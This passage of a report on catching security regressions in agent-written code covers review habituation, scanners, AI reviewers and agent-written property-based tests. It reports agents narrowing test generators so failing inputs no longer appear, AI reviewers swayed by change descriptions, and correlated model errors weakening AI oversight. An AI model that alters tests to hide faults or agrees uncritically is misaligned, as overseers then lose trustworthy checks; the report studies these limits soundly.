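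Perry and colleagues had 47 participants write code for security-related tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing a finished change, so the experiment doesn't establish how strong automation bias is in review.

### Can comments reveal a reviewer who has stopped looking?

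Someone who has approved dozens of good changes from an agent may read the next one less carefully. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for this habituation in 11,429 reviews from the AIDev dataset, spanning 207 days in 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

Reviewers approved 30.5 percent of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6 percent in the second. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving and 28 percent became less so. Approval of human pull requests didn't show the same trend in the months when the data overlapped, which makes it less likely that reviewers relaxed their standards in general.

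The rise could be due to habituation, but it could also be due to better code, since agents may have improved during those months and people may have learned which tasks to give them. Yu and colleagues had no data on faults discovered after merging, so they could not tell careless approvals from correct ones.

The researchers then tested whether the wording of 10,104 comments showed signs of habituation. They measured vocabulary variety, information per word, references to specific code, and how often reviewers asked for action. None of these measures declined consistently as reviewers gained experience with agents.

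A less direct method did find a change. A small language model converted each comment into 384 numbers, so that comments with similar meanings have similar numbers. Reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than a random division of the same comments would produce. The researchers used these differences to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether five consecutive comments came from the first or second half of a reviewer's sequence.

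The classifier scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Always answering "second half" would score 0.71, because 55 percent of the groups of comments came from the second half. The classifier was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always giving that answer, but it assigned about six in ten of the groups from the first half to the second.

Even a perfect score would not show that the classifier could detect carelessness, because it was trained only to tell early comments from late ones. A reviewer's comments will also change if the project moves from login pages to payment forms, or if the agent stops making a familiar mistake. The classifier also cannot detect the most worrying form of habituation, in which a reviewer approves everything without comment, because there is no text to analyse.

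The study also doesn't support using the wording of comments as an early warning, because approval rates tended to change before how technical the comments were did. At most, a shift in someone's comments could prompt a team to check that person's recent approvals. To show that such a shift signals danger, researchers would have to compare it with the flaws those reviewers missed.

### From one short review to a day of agents' work

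The weaknesses of these studies push the results in different directions. Most participants in the two Zurich experiments were working developers, so a lack of professional experience can't explain the low detection rates. They were also volunteers who finished an unpaid task, so they may have been more conscientious than the average reviewer. Only 146 of the 472 people who opened the 2021 study appear in its results. But the participants had nothing at stake, and Braz and colleagues note that people may pay more attention when reviewing their own projects. The result on provenance bias relies much more heavily on students, and the few professionals in that experiment didn't show the effect.

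The experiments' tasks were easier than reviewing much of the code that agents produce. The code was self-contained and at most 160 lines long, while agents' merged security changes in Siddiq and colleagues' data averaged more than ten times that length. In a real project, the rule that a change breaks may be in a file the diff doesn't show. But reviewers who know the project may remember the rule, whereas the code in the experiments was new to every participant.

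All the code in the Zurich experiments predates coding agents, but reviewers need the same knowledge to recognise a missing range check whether a person or an agent left it out. Flaws without a familiar pattern should therefore be hard to spot in agents' code too, and asking reviewers to look for security problems should still help. The exact percentages probably won't carry over, because agents' changes differ from people's in size, style and the kinds of mistakes they contain.

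These experiments don't resemble a full day of reviewing. Each participant in the Zurich studies read one change, which was certain to contain a flaw, while a maintainer may read dozens in a day, few of them flawed. Fatigue and the rarity of flaws would both tend to lower detection. The 46 percent who found the logged password had read the security request minutes earlier, and the request might lose its effect as it becomes routine.

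## What do scanners and AI reviewers catch and miss?

Many projects also run automatic checks on every pull request because software, unlike human reviewers, doesn't tire. Some of these checks are static scanners, and others are AI reviewers, which are language models that read a change and describe any problems they find.

### How a static scanner works

The simplest scanner rules match the text or structure of code. One rule flags every call to `strcat`, a C function that joins two pieces of text without checking whether the result fits in the memory reserved for it. The rule is fast, but it flags harmless calls along with dangerous ones.

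Other rules follow data through the program, a technique called taint analysis. The documentation of Semgrep explains it in terms of sources, sinks and sanitizers. A source is a place where untrusted data enters, such as a web form. A sink is an operation that such data could turn into an attack, such as a database query. A sanitizer is a step that checks or cleans the data on the way. The scanner reports a finding when data from a source reaches a sink without passing a sanitizer, as in this Python code:

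```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The first line is the source, the second carries the user's text into the query, and the third is the sink. This is the SQL injection flaw from the Zurich experiment. The three lines are together here, but in real programs they are often in different functions. According to GitHub's documentation for its scanner CodeQL, following data across a whole program takes much more computing, so rule writers should narrow their sources and sinks.

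Neither kind of rule catches the simplified sharing function, which lost its expiry check. The function calls nothing dangerous, and the data takes its normal route from the service to a user. The result is wrong only because this user's share has expired, and a scanner's general rules don't cover share expiry. A code checker could flag that the function no longer uses the argument `now`, but unused arguments are usually harmless, so the warning would look like a minor cleanup issue.

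MITRE's catalogue entry on missing authorization, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 862*, describes the same limit. Scanners can recognise common methods and widely used libraries for checking permissions, but they generally have difficulty with a project's own scheme. A team can write its own scanner rule, such as one requiring every function that returns a document to call `allow` first. That rule would catch a new route that skips the check, but not an edit that weakens `allow` itself.

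### A solver against six scanners

The most striking figures on scanners come from *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026). Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, which makes COBALT, the detection engine that performed best in their study.

The study tested seven models on 500 requests for short pieces of code, 100 in each of five areas: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and the handling of user input. The requests described ordinary jobs, such as writing a C function that reads n integers from a file and returns them in newly allocated memory. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the most capable models of the time.

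COBALT first searched the code for suspicious patterns. Where it could, it then turned the suspicion into a formula for Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. All seven models produced code like this:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result that reaches 2³² wraps round to zero, so the product can come out far too small. The solver therefore looked for a 32-bit number n such that

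4n mod 2³² < n.

One solution is n = 2³⁰ + 1. Four times this number is 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4. The program would reserve four bytes, enough for one integer, and then write more than a billion integers.

COBALT flagged 55.8 percent of the 3,500 pieces of code, with rates from 48.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4 percent for GPT-4o. The solver confirmed 1,055 findings, so at most about 30 percent of the pieces have a proven flaw. The other findings are pattern matches, the same kind of evidence an ordinary scanner provides.

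The comparison with other scanners used an earlier set of 50 requests, each given to five models. COBALT flagged 162 of the resulting 250 programs, and the solver confirmed flaws in 90 of them.

| Scanner | Programs examined | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | All 250 | 16 |
| Bandit | All 250 | 5 |
| Cppcheck | 87 in C | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 in C | 0 |
| FlawFinder | 87 in C | 4 |
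| CodeQL | 90 with proven flaws | 0 |

Together, the six scanners missed 88 of the 90 programs with proven flaws, or 97.8 percent. Semgrep flagged the other two, but only because of a call to `strcat` in the same code, not because it detected the overflow.

The scanners missed the overflows because nothing in the code marked `n` as untrusted. Each program was a fragment, and `n` was often a parameter with no caller to supply it, so taint analysis had no source to start from. A rule that flagged every multiplication inside `malloc` would have found these lines, along with many safe ones.

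### Does the test favour the solver?

The solver proves that a dangerous value exists among all 32-bit values of n, but not that an attacker can supply it. A real program may limit n before calling the function, or n may come from somewhere an attacker can't reach. The proof also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers are 64-bit, and on these C calculates `n * sizeof(int)` in 64 bits, so the result doesn't wrap round. The program then requests about four gigabytes, which may fail.

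Blain and Noiseux partly anticipated this objection by building attacks for seven findings, and six of the attacks succeeded. Four of the six were memory faults, and the other two were a cracked password and an SQL injection. Because they selected the seven findings, six out of seven can't be taken as the success rate for all 1,055.

The requests also favored COBALT. Two of the five areas they covered were memory allocation and integer arithmetic, where COBALT flagged 67 and 87 percent of the code, compared with 25 percent for cryptography. The 90 proven flaws include only those COBALT found, so a flaw that only another scanner detected could not count against it. Of the 90 programs, 22 were in Python, whose ordinary integers don't overflow, and the paper gives the solver's formula only for overflow.

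The 97.8 percent figure is therefore good evidence that common scanners miss unguarded size calculations in isolated functions, but it is not an estimate of how many security flaws they miss in general. It also does not cover lost permission checks, because the authentication requests were about password hashing, tokens and sessions.

Blain and Noiseux also gave 89 of the programs with proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable (78.7 percent), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. They contrast this with the 55.8 percent of code that COBALT flagged, and conclude that models have the knowledge to recognise these flaws but don't apply it when writing code. The two percentages come from different sets of requests and have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully compared.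 The conclusion can still hold, because each model recognised flaws it had just written, as did the agents that had copied flaws from nearby code. But the experiment included no sound programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100 percent.

### From spelling mistakes to root causes

An AI reviewer of a pull request usually receives the diff, a description of the change and access to the rest of the project. If it runs as an agent, it can open other files and search for code that calls a changed function. It returns a list of findings, each with a location and an explanation, and often a severity and a confidence level. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that the description can sway an AI reviewer, and that withholding it restored detection in all the affected cases.

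One early AI reviewer found almost no vulnerabilities. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested a preview version of that feature in early 2025 on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code. It made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. On the training application WebGoat, it reviewed 1,011 files and left one comment, about a typo. On a version of the network tool Wireshark with many memory flaws, it reviewed 878 files and left no comments. Pull requests of that size are very unusual, which may have hurt the results, but the reviewer also missed an SQL injection in a test case of only a few files.

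Models improved quickly after that. *Secure coding with AI*, summarised in *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, tested models on 56 vulnerabilities in AI-generated C, C++ and C# code. Detection and repair rates rose from about 50 percent in October 2024 to between 75 and 80 percent in September 2025. The researchers had found the vulnerabilities with static scanners and confirmed them by hand, so the test can't show whether models find what scanners miss.

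The largest recent test, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of these changes, an attack failed before the change, succeeded after it and failed again after the later repair, which confirmed when the vulnerability was introduced. The reviewers saw the change, its commit message and the project, but not the project's history. A finding counted only if another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged that it explained the root cause.

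| Reviewer | Flaws found | Repaired changes that still drew a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 75.8% |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance. In 68 percent of all misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. In the download tool curl, for example, a nine-line change left a pointer to memory that the program later freed. All eight models commented on the right file, but four reported a memory leak and the three GPT models reported a logic bug. A developer who fixed the problem as described could leave the real flaw in place.

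Average recall was 73 percent for memory-safety flaws but only 52 percent for logic errors, which are more like a lost permission check. Recall also fell when understanding a flaw required reading more of the code, from 70 percent for flaws rooted in one file to 39 percent for those spread over five or more files.

Permission flaws feature more prominently in a smaller study at Airbnb, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) started from vulnerabilities, many of them permission flaws, that outside researchers, hired testers or the company's engineers had confirmed. They traced 40 back to the pull requests that introduced them and ran the company's AI reviewer on those requests. In a second test, on 49 vulnerabilities, the reviewer audited existing code instead of a change.

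| Model | Found in the pull request | Found in the existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 points. Two differences between models clearly exceed chance: GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 on pull requests, and Sonnet 4.6 did better than Opus 4.7 on existing code. These models are also older than the top models in the previous table.

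The run records help explain the misses. Opus 4.7 opened no files for 12 of the 40 pull requests. These were mostly small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri say this kind of change most often introduces authorisation flaws unnoticed. The simplified sharing function is a change of that size. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes saw a permission check on a neighbouring function and assumed that it also covered the one under review. In another case, it described a way round the permission system as an unconventional coding approach, while GPT-5.5 recognised that anyone could use it to act on behalf of any user.

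Both studies include only flaws that got past earlier checks and into the software, so their recall figures are most relevant to a team that wants to add an AI reviewer to the checks it already has.

### Fourteen true warnings and 49 false ones

Neither study measured precision, the share of warnings that point to real flaws. A reviewer that catches most flaws can still have low precision if flaws are rare. If 20 of 1,000 changes contain a regression, a reviewer that catches 70 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other 980 would flag 14 changes correctly and 49 wrongly. Its precision would be about 22 percent.

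| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a regression | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

The precision is 14/63, or 22 percent, so more than three in four warnings are false. In general, if a share p of changes is flawed, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

In this example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 22 to 29 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 59 percent, a larger gain because almost all the changes are sound. Even at 22 percent precision, the warnings are useful because they reduce the number of changes to inspect closely from 1,000 to 63. Only 0.6 percent of the remaining changes are flawed, compared with 2 percent of the original 1,000.

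The 5 percent false-alarm rate is an assumption, and some current reviewers probably have a much higher one. In Yang and colleagues' test, the models reported at least one problem in 60 to 97 percent of the changes whose known flaw had been repaired. Some of these findings may be real, since the code could contain other flaws, and most of the models had instructions to report every plausible failure. But if a reviewer raised a false alarm on 60 percent of sound changes, the example's 14 true warnings would come with 588 false ones, a precision of about 2 percent.

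Airbnb's instructions for pull requests, by contrast, tell the model to leave out findings below a set level of confidence, and to miss a theoretical problem rather than add noise. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think this contributed to the low recall on pull requests. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in two security-focused review programs. OpenAI's Codex Security reported fewer findings than GPT-5.6 sol did in the ordinary Codex program, and its recall was 8.3 points lower. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points, but it averaged 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5 and cost about ten times as much.

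Measuring false alarms requires safe code as well as flawed code. In *Secure coding with AI*, the models reported several possible vulnerabilities in a file whose only line wrote a message to an error log. AWS has released the Deception Benchmark, which has 14,822 samples of vulnerable code and of safe code that looks risky. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) labels 676 vulnerabilities and 120 pieces of safe code that look risky in 26 Python projects. Precision depends on the mix of cases. A tool that flagged everything would have a precision of 85 percent on the 796 entries in RealVuln, but 2 percent on the 1,000 changes in the example.

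### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working time on review, and agents now write code faster than people can read it. If every change still needs human approval, either the queue grows or reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. Monperrus argues that agents can serve the purposes of review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge, more cheaply and on every change. People would approve only high-risk changes, new architecture and code that legally requires a responsible person.

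Only 21 percent of the reviewers in the Zurich experiment found the unchecked number at first, which supports part of this argument. But Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of the cited evidence is about how well agents fix bugs. The essay also calls agents' reviews deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, but Amro and Alalfi saw Copilot make no comments on one application and seven when they asked again. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also warn that detection rates vary between identical runs.

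It is harder to decide which changes are high-risk. Monperrus considers an agent's approval sufficient for the vast majority of bug fixes and refactorings, but bug fixes and refactorings caused many of Mozilla's security regressions. The simplified sharing function would look like a routine refactoring. An organisation could treat every edit to access rules as high-risk, but it would first have to find all those rules.

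Monperrus also raises an objection to the proposal. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook the mistakes that the writer tends to make. To address this, the essay suggests using specialised security models and requiring several independent reviewers to all approve a change.

### When do two checks miss the same flaw?

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose two checks each miss 30 percent of regressions. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. If they fail on exactly the same cases, they still miss 30 percent. Of the 20 regressions in the earlier example, an average of 1.8 would get past both checks in the first case and six in the second.

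A second check also adds false alarms. If each check independently flags 5 percent of sound changes, together they flag 9.75 percent. The team then gets about 18 true warnings and 96 false ones, so precision falls from 22 to 16 percent.

In Yang and colleagues' results, the AI reviewers tended to miss the same flaws. The three best reviewers missed 58, 63 and 67 of the 265 flaws. If their failures were independent, all three would have missed the same flaw only three or four times, but they did so 27 times. Combining the three still reduced the share of missed flaws to 10 percent, from 22 percent for the best one alone. Adding the other five models caught only four more flaws. All eight missed the remaining 23, although multiplying their miss rates predicts fewer than one. This overlap could come from shared training data, flaws that are hard for any reviewer, or errors by the judge.

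In the Airbnb study, all three models consistently failed to notice when a response exposed a field meant only for internal use, because nothing in the code identified the field as internal. Another model reading the same code would lack that information too. The three models also missed flaws in business logic and cases where untrusted data passed through many services.

General research on language models suggests that the problem may grow. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The first paper's main analysis uses multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may differ in code review. In either setting, two approvals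 are hard to interpret because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, agreement alone doesn't show whether both judgements are correct or share a mistake.

Using a different model for the second review may help somewhat. Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors of various kinds in 30 pieces of work written by Claude (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

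A second model can also make code worse if it is allowed to rewrite it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed and corrected each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that worked from 71.6 to 89.7 percent. GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's share from 91.4 to 82.8 percent, fixing three solutions but breaking 13. The tests checked whether the programs worked, not whether they were secure.

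Scanners and language models work so differently that they may share fewer failures than two language models would. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had Claude models write and then repair short Python programs. Repairs based on an AI reviewer's findings reduced scanner warnings by 42 percent, and adding warnings from CodeQL and Bandit raised the reduction to 57 percent. Part of that extra reduction comes from the test design, because the same two scanners measured the result. Between 15 and 22 percent of the repairs also introduced a type of warning absent from the original program, so fixes prompted by a reviewer need checking like any other change.

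## What can property-based testing catch?

A test can expose the flaw in the simplified sharing function even if no scanner pattern matches it and no reviewer notices it, because the function gives a wrong answer when run with an expired share. But somebody has to think of trying an expired share. In property-based testing, a developer states a general rule about the code, and a tool generates many inputs and checks the rule on each.

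Claessen and Hughes's *QuickCheck* introduced property-based testing in 2000 with a tool for the programming language Haskell. Many other languages now have similar tools. The best known for Python is Hypothesis.

### From a rule to a failing input

A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write it in this form:

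for every x, if pre(x) then P(x, f(x)).

Here f is the function under test, pre(x) means that x is an input the function has to handle, and P decides whether the output is acceptable for that input. For the document service, the access rule itself can serve as the property:

```python
@given(users, documents, times)
def test_allow(user, doc, now):
    share = doc.shares.get(user)
    current = share is not None and now < share.expiry
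    assert allow(user, doc, now) == (user == doc.owner or current)
```

The last line fails if the function refuses someone who should get in or admits someone who shouldn't. The names in the first line are generators, which Hypothesis calls strategies. A developer builds them from ready-made parts for numbers, text and lists. `users` could pick a name from a short list, `times` could pick a whole number, and `documents` could pick an owner and add shares for a few other people, with random expiry times.

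Hypothesis runs the test on 100 generated inputs by default. The original function passes every time, but the simplified one fails on the first input where the reader isn't the owner and the reader's share has expired.

The first failing input may include details unrelated to the fault. For example, it might be a document with seven shares, opened at time 48,213. The tool therefore shrinks the input by trying versions with fewer shares and smaller numbers. Whenever a simpler version still fails, the tool continues from that one, and it stops when none of the simplifications it tries fails. The developer might then see only that Ann owns a document, Ben has a share that expires at time 0, and Ben can open the document at time 0.

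This test repeats the rule that the original function already contained, which may look like wasted work. The repetition pays off when someone later changes the function but not the test. A property can also cover only part of the rule. For example, deleting expired shares should never change who can read a document:

allow(u, d, t) = allow(u, d′, t), where d′ is d without the shares that have expired by time t.

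The simplified function breaks this property too, because it gives Ben access before the deletion and denies it afterwards. The property doesn't involve owners, so it would still hold if the team later let administrators read every document.

### Why the generator matters as much as the property

Let p be the share of generated inputs that expose a fault, and n the number of independent trials. One trial misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n trials miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

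1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the document service, p depends on how many people the generator chooses from. Suppose every generated document has shares for two people, half of all shares have expired, and the generator picks the reader at random from 50 people. The reader then has a share in 2 of 50 cases, and half of those shares have expired, so p is 0.02.

| People to choose from | p | Chance of detection in 100 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
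|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | Over 99.99% | 14 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 87% | 149 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01% | About 3 million |

A few made-up users expose this fault more reliably than realistic data. A generator that drew on all 1,000 of the service's users would miss it in about nine runs out of ten. A generator limited to five made-up users finds it almost every time, because the same people keep turning up as owners, readers and holders of shares. QuickCheck helps testers choose suitable data, since Claessen and Hughes gave it functions for writing generators and for observing what kinds of inputs they produce.

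p also depends on the property being tested. If the team tests only that a stranger with no share never gets in, the simplified function passes on every input, so p is zero and no number of trials would find a failure.

The formula also assumes the trials are independent, which isn't always true. On Linux, programs that start one after another usually get consecutive process IDs. A test of Debian's faulty random number generator could therefore have made thousands of keys in a row on one machine without a repeat. Some faults have a tiny p whatever the inputs are, because they depend on timing. Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to exploit the OpenSSH regression, even though it was aiming for the right moment. At that rate, 100 trials would have had a 1 percent chance of success.

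### Testing that secrets stay secret

The sharing rule can fail on a single input, but violations of some security properties only show up when two runs are compared. The best-known example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. A single output isn't enough to tell whether it depends on a secret. A tester has to run the program twice with different secrets and everything else the same, then check whether the public outputs differ.

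Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, used QuickCheck to test this property on a simple simulated computer. The computer labels every number as public or secret, and its rules determine the label of each result. Write S₁ ≈ S₂ if two states of the computer differ only in their secret numbers. The property is then:

if S₁ ≈ S₂, and the two runs finish in states S₁′ and S₂′, then S₁′ ≈ S₂′.

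The researchers put faults into the rules one at a time and measured how long QuickCheck took to find each. One faulty rule labelled the sum of a secret and a public number as public. A short program exposes this fault by adding a secret number, 0 in one run and 1 in the other, to a public number and storing the result. The stored number is labelled public but differs between the runs. Another faulty rule kept the public label on a number loaded from a secret address, even though the number reveals something about the address.

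Two independently generated states would almost never differ only in their secrets, so the researchers generated one state and changed its secret parts to get the other. They then tried five ways of generating the program that both runs execute.

| How the generator chose instructions | Average steps per run | Time to find the addition fault | Time to find the loading fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.47 | 83 s | Not found in 5 minutes |
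| More often those that keep a program going or end it properly | 2.69 | 5.3 s | Not found in 5 minutes |
| Also in short sequences that make sense together | 3.86 | 0.56 s | 73 s |
| Also with valid memory addresses | 4.22 | 0.03 s | 2.3 s |
| Only those that can run in the current state | 11.6 | 0.0009 s | 0.004 s |

Most of the random programs crashed immediately, usually by trying to take a number from an empty stack, so they never reached the faulty rules. QuickCheck also discarded 79 percent of the random tests because at least one run didn't finish properly, compared with 4 percent for the best generator. Testing the same property, the best generator ran about a seventh as many tests per second but found the addition fault almost 100,000 times faster.

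Testing a stricter property also helped. After adding jumps and function calls to the computer, the researchers planted a fault that even their best generator didn't find in five minutes. They then compared the two runs after a single step from arbitrary starting states, rather than at the end of the programs, and found the fault in less than a millisecond on average. This took more expertise, because they had to define what must stay equal at every intermediate step and prove that the stricter property implied the original one.

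The faults in the last and most complex version of the computer are the closest to security regressions. Hriţcu and colleagues made many of them by deleting part of a working security check or dropping a secret label. Tests of the original end-of-run property failed to find many of these faults within five minutes. The best version of the method found them all, each in a quarter of a second or less on average.

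These times show what experts can achieve on a small model after tuning the property and the generators against known faults, not how quickly a team would find an unknown flaw in a large application. While later proving that their final design was secure, the experts found a serious flaw in their definition of which states an observer could tell apart. The tests had missed it because of an error in one of the generators.

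The same idea could protect the document service. If two copies of the service differ only in the text of a document Ben has no right to read, everything Ben can see should be the same in both. The simplified sharing function breaks this property, and so would an export button that never calls `allow`. A test of `allow` alone can't catch the export button's flaw, because `allow` still gives the right answer whenever something calls it.

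### Can AI agents write the properties?

Developers use property-based tests less than ordinary tests, partly because useful properties are hard to think of. Language models can read the documentation and code of a whole project, so researchers have tried using them to come up with properties.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 examined 100 popular Python packages. It searched the code, its documentation and the functions that called it for claims about how the code should behave. It wrote Hypothesis tests for these claims, ran them, and decided whether each failure was a real bug or a mistake in the test. The agent produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers checked 50 of them and judged 56 percent valid (95 percent confidence interval, 42 to 70 percent) and 32 percent both valid and worth reporting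 to the developers.

The 56 percent rate doesn't quite describe all 984 reports, because the researchers sampled only from the 80 percent that a model had ranked highest. The rate was higher among the 21 reports with a perfect score on a revised ranking, of which 18 were valid. If 56 percent of all the reports were valid, each valid bug would have cost about $10 in model fees.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compiler Clang and OpenSSH. Most were much harder to test than a Python package. One of the bugs was in cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. A job was set to run every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, but cronie's listing of upcoming jobs also included midnight on Monday. The agent found the bug by comparing cronie's output with that of a 92-line Python model it had written from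 the rules in the manual. A rule about when a share expires could be tested the same way.

The researchers filed 180 bug reports based on the agent's tests. The programs' maintainers confirmed 65 as new bugs and 44 as bugs that other people had already reported, rejected three, and had not yet decided on the other 68. Keeping the rejection rate this low required a lot of filtering. Two of the researchers examined 30 of the agent's unfiltered test failures and found only nine real ones. Before any report was filed, an AI agent discarded false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining case.

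Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. In the other 156, the program kept running and gave a wrong result, as the simplified sharing function does, so a tool that detects only crashes would have missed them.

Neither study can show how many bugs the agent overlooked, because nobody knows how many the programs contained. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved this in *PBT-Bench* by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and dividing the bugs into 100 problems. Each library still passed its own tests with the bugs in place, as a project with an unnoticed regression would. The agents could read the documentation and wrote Hypothesis tests, each of which tried 200 inputs. A bug counted as found if a test failed with the bug present and passed with it removed.

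The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4 percent of the bugs on average, and the weakest of the nine models found 42.1 percent. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2 percent, which is not clearly different from the best score. But when asked only to write a failing test, with no mention of property-based testing, Opus 4.8 found 39.3 percent and usually stopped after exposing one bug. Almost all of its improvement came from being told to use Hypothesis and test everything in the documentation. Giving it a list of useful kinds of property made almost no further difference.

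The score doesn't penalize tests that also fail on correct code, so an 83 percent detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that a property-based test couldn't be expected to find, such as those that depend on a network or a database.

None of the three studies reports how many of its bugs concerned security. Maaz and colleagues sent five bugs to developers, including negative results from a NumPy function that should never return them and a colour code with a missing bracket. The most relevant to security was a function that computed the same fingerprint for every list. The agent noted that this would be critical if the function were used for security, but the study doesn't show that it was. Jing and colleagues sort their planted bugs into eleven main types, none of which is about security. The type closest to a lost protection is "missing operation",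 with 29 bugs. Naziri and colleagues don't say how many of their 65 new bugs concerned security, although OpenSSH was among the programs. The success rates show that agents can write useful properties, but not how often those properties would catch a lost access check.

### Tests that avoid the fault

The agents' failures on PBT-Bench fit the detection formula. Jing and colleagues examined 160 cases in which an agent using Hypothesis missed a bug. In 31 percent, the agent told Hypothesis to skip the inputs that would have exposed the bug. One test discarded every input in which two values were equal, although the bug appeared only in those cases. In another 31 percent, the generator drew from the wrong range. In a test of a cache whose entries expire, DeepSeek V3.2 drew the time from all whole numbers, although the bug appeared only at particular seconds. A sharing function that used `<=`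 instead of `<` in its expiry check would be similarly hard to catch, because it would be wrong only at the exact moment of expiry. A better generator would pick the expiry time first and then try times just before, at and just after it.

Agents can also narrow a generator after it has produced a failing input. In the two bug-hunting studies, the agent's instructions are to change the test if it considers a failure to be a false alarm, for example by restricting the inputs. If the function admits a user with an expired share and the agent decides that this is intended, the final test may never try an expired share again. Naziri and colleagues saw a related problem in PyTorch, a machine learning library. The agent correctly reported a bug, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that triggered it. They recommend keeping a record of the inputs an agent excludes.

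Some rules are difficult to test because the program's output doesn't show whether it followed them. To find out whether cronie had read a line as a setting or a job, the agent put 1,000 settings before it. Cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, so an error meant it had counted the line as another one. Catching a web application that silently sends a private file to an outside service would require a similar trick, or a test that can observe the application's network traffic.

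### Where the property comes from

Somebody must think of a property before any tool can test it. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function tested only for whether its output is in order, which would pass even if it lost half the numbers. Security rules are especially easy to leave out. Deng and colleagues found that most vulnerabilities in the vibe-coded applications broke rules that the user had never stated. An agent that takes properties only from the documentation and code has no basis for testing such rules.

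A more serious problem arises when an agent infers the rule from code that has already lost a protection. After the simplification, the sharing function lets anyone on a document's list of shares read it. An agent could reasonably turn that behavior into a property, and the test would pass on every input. If a developer later restored the expiry check, the test would fail even though the code was now correct.

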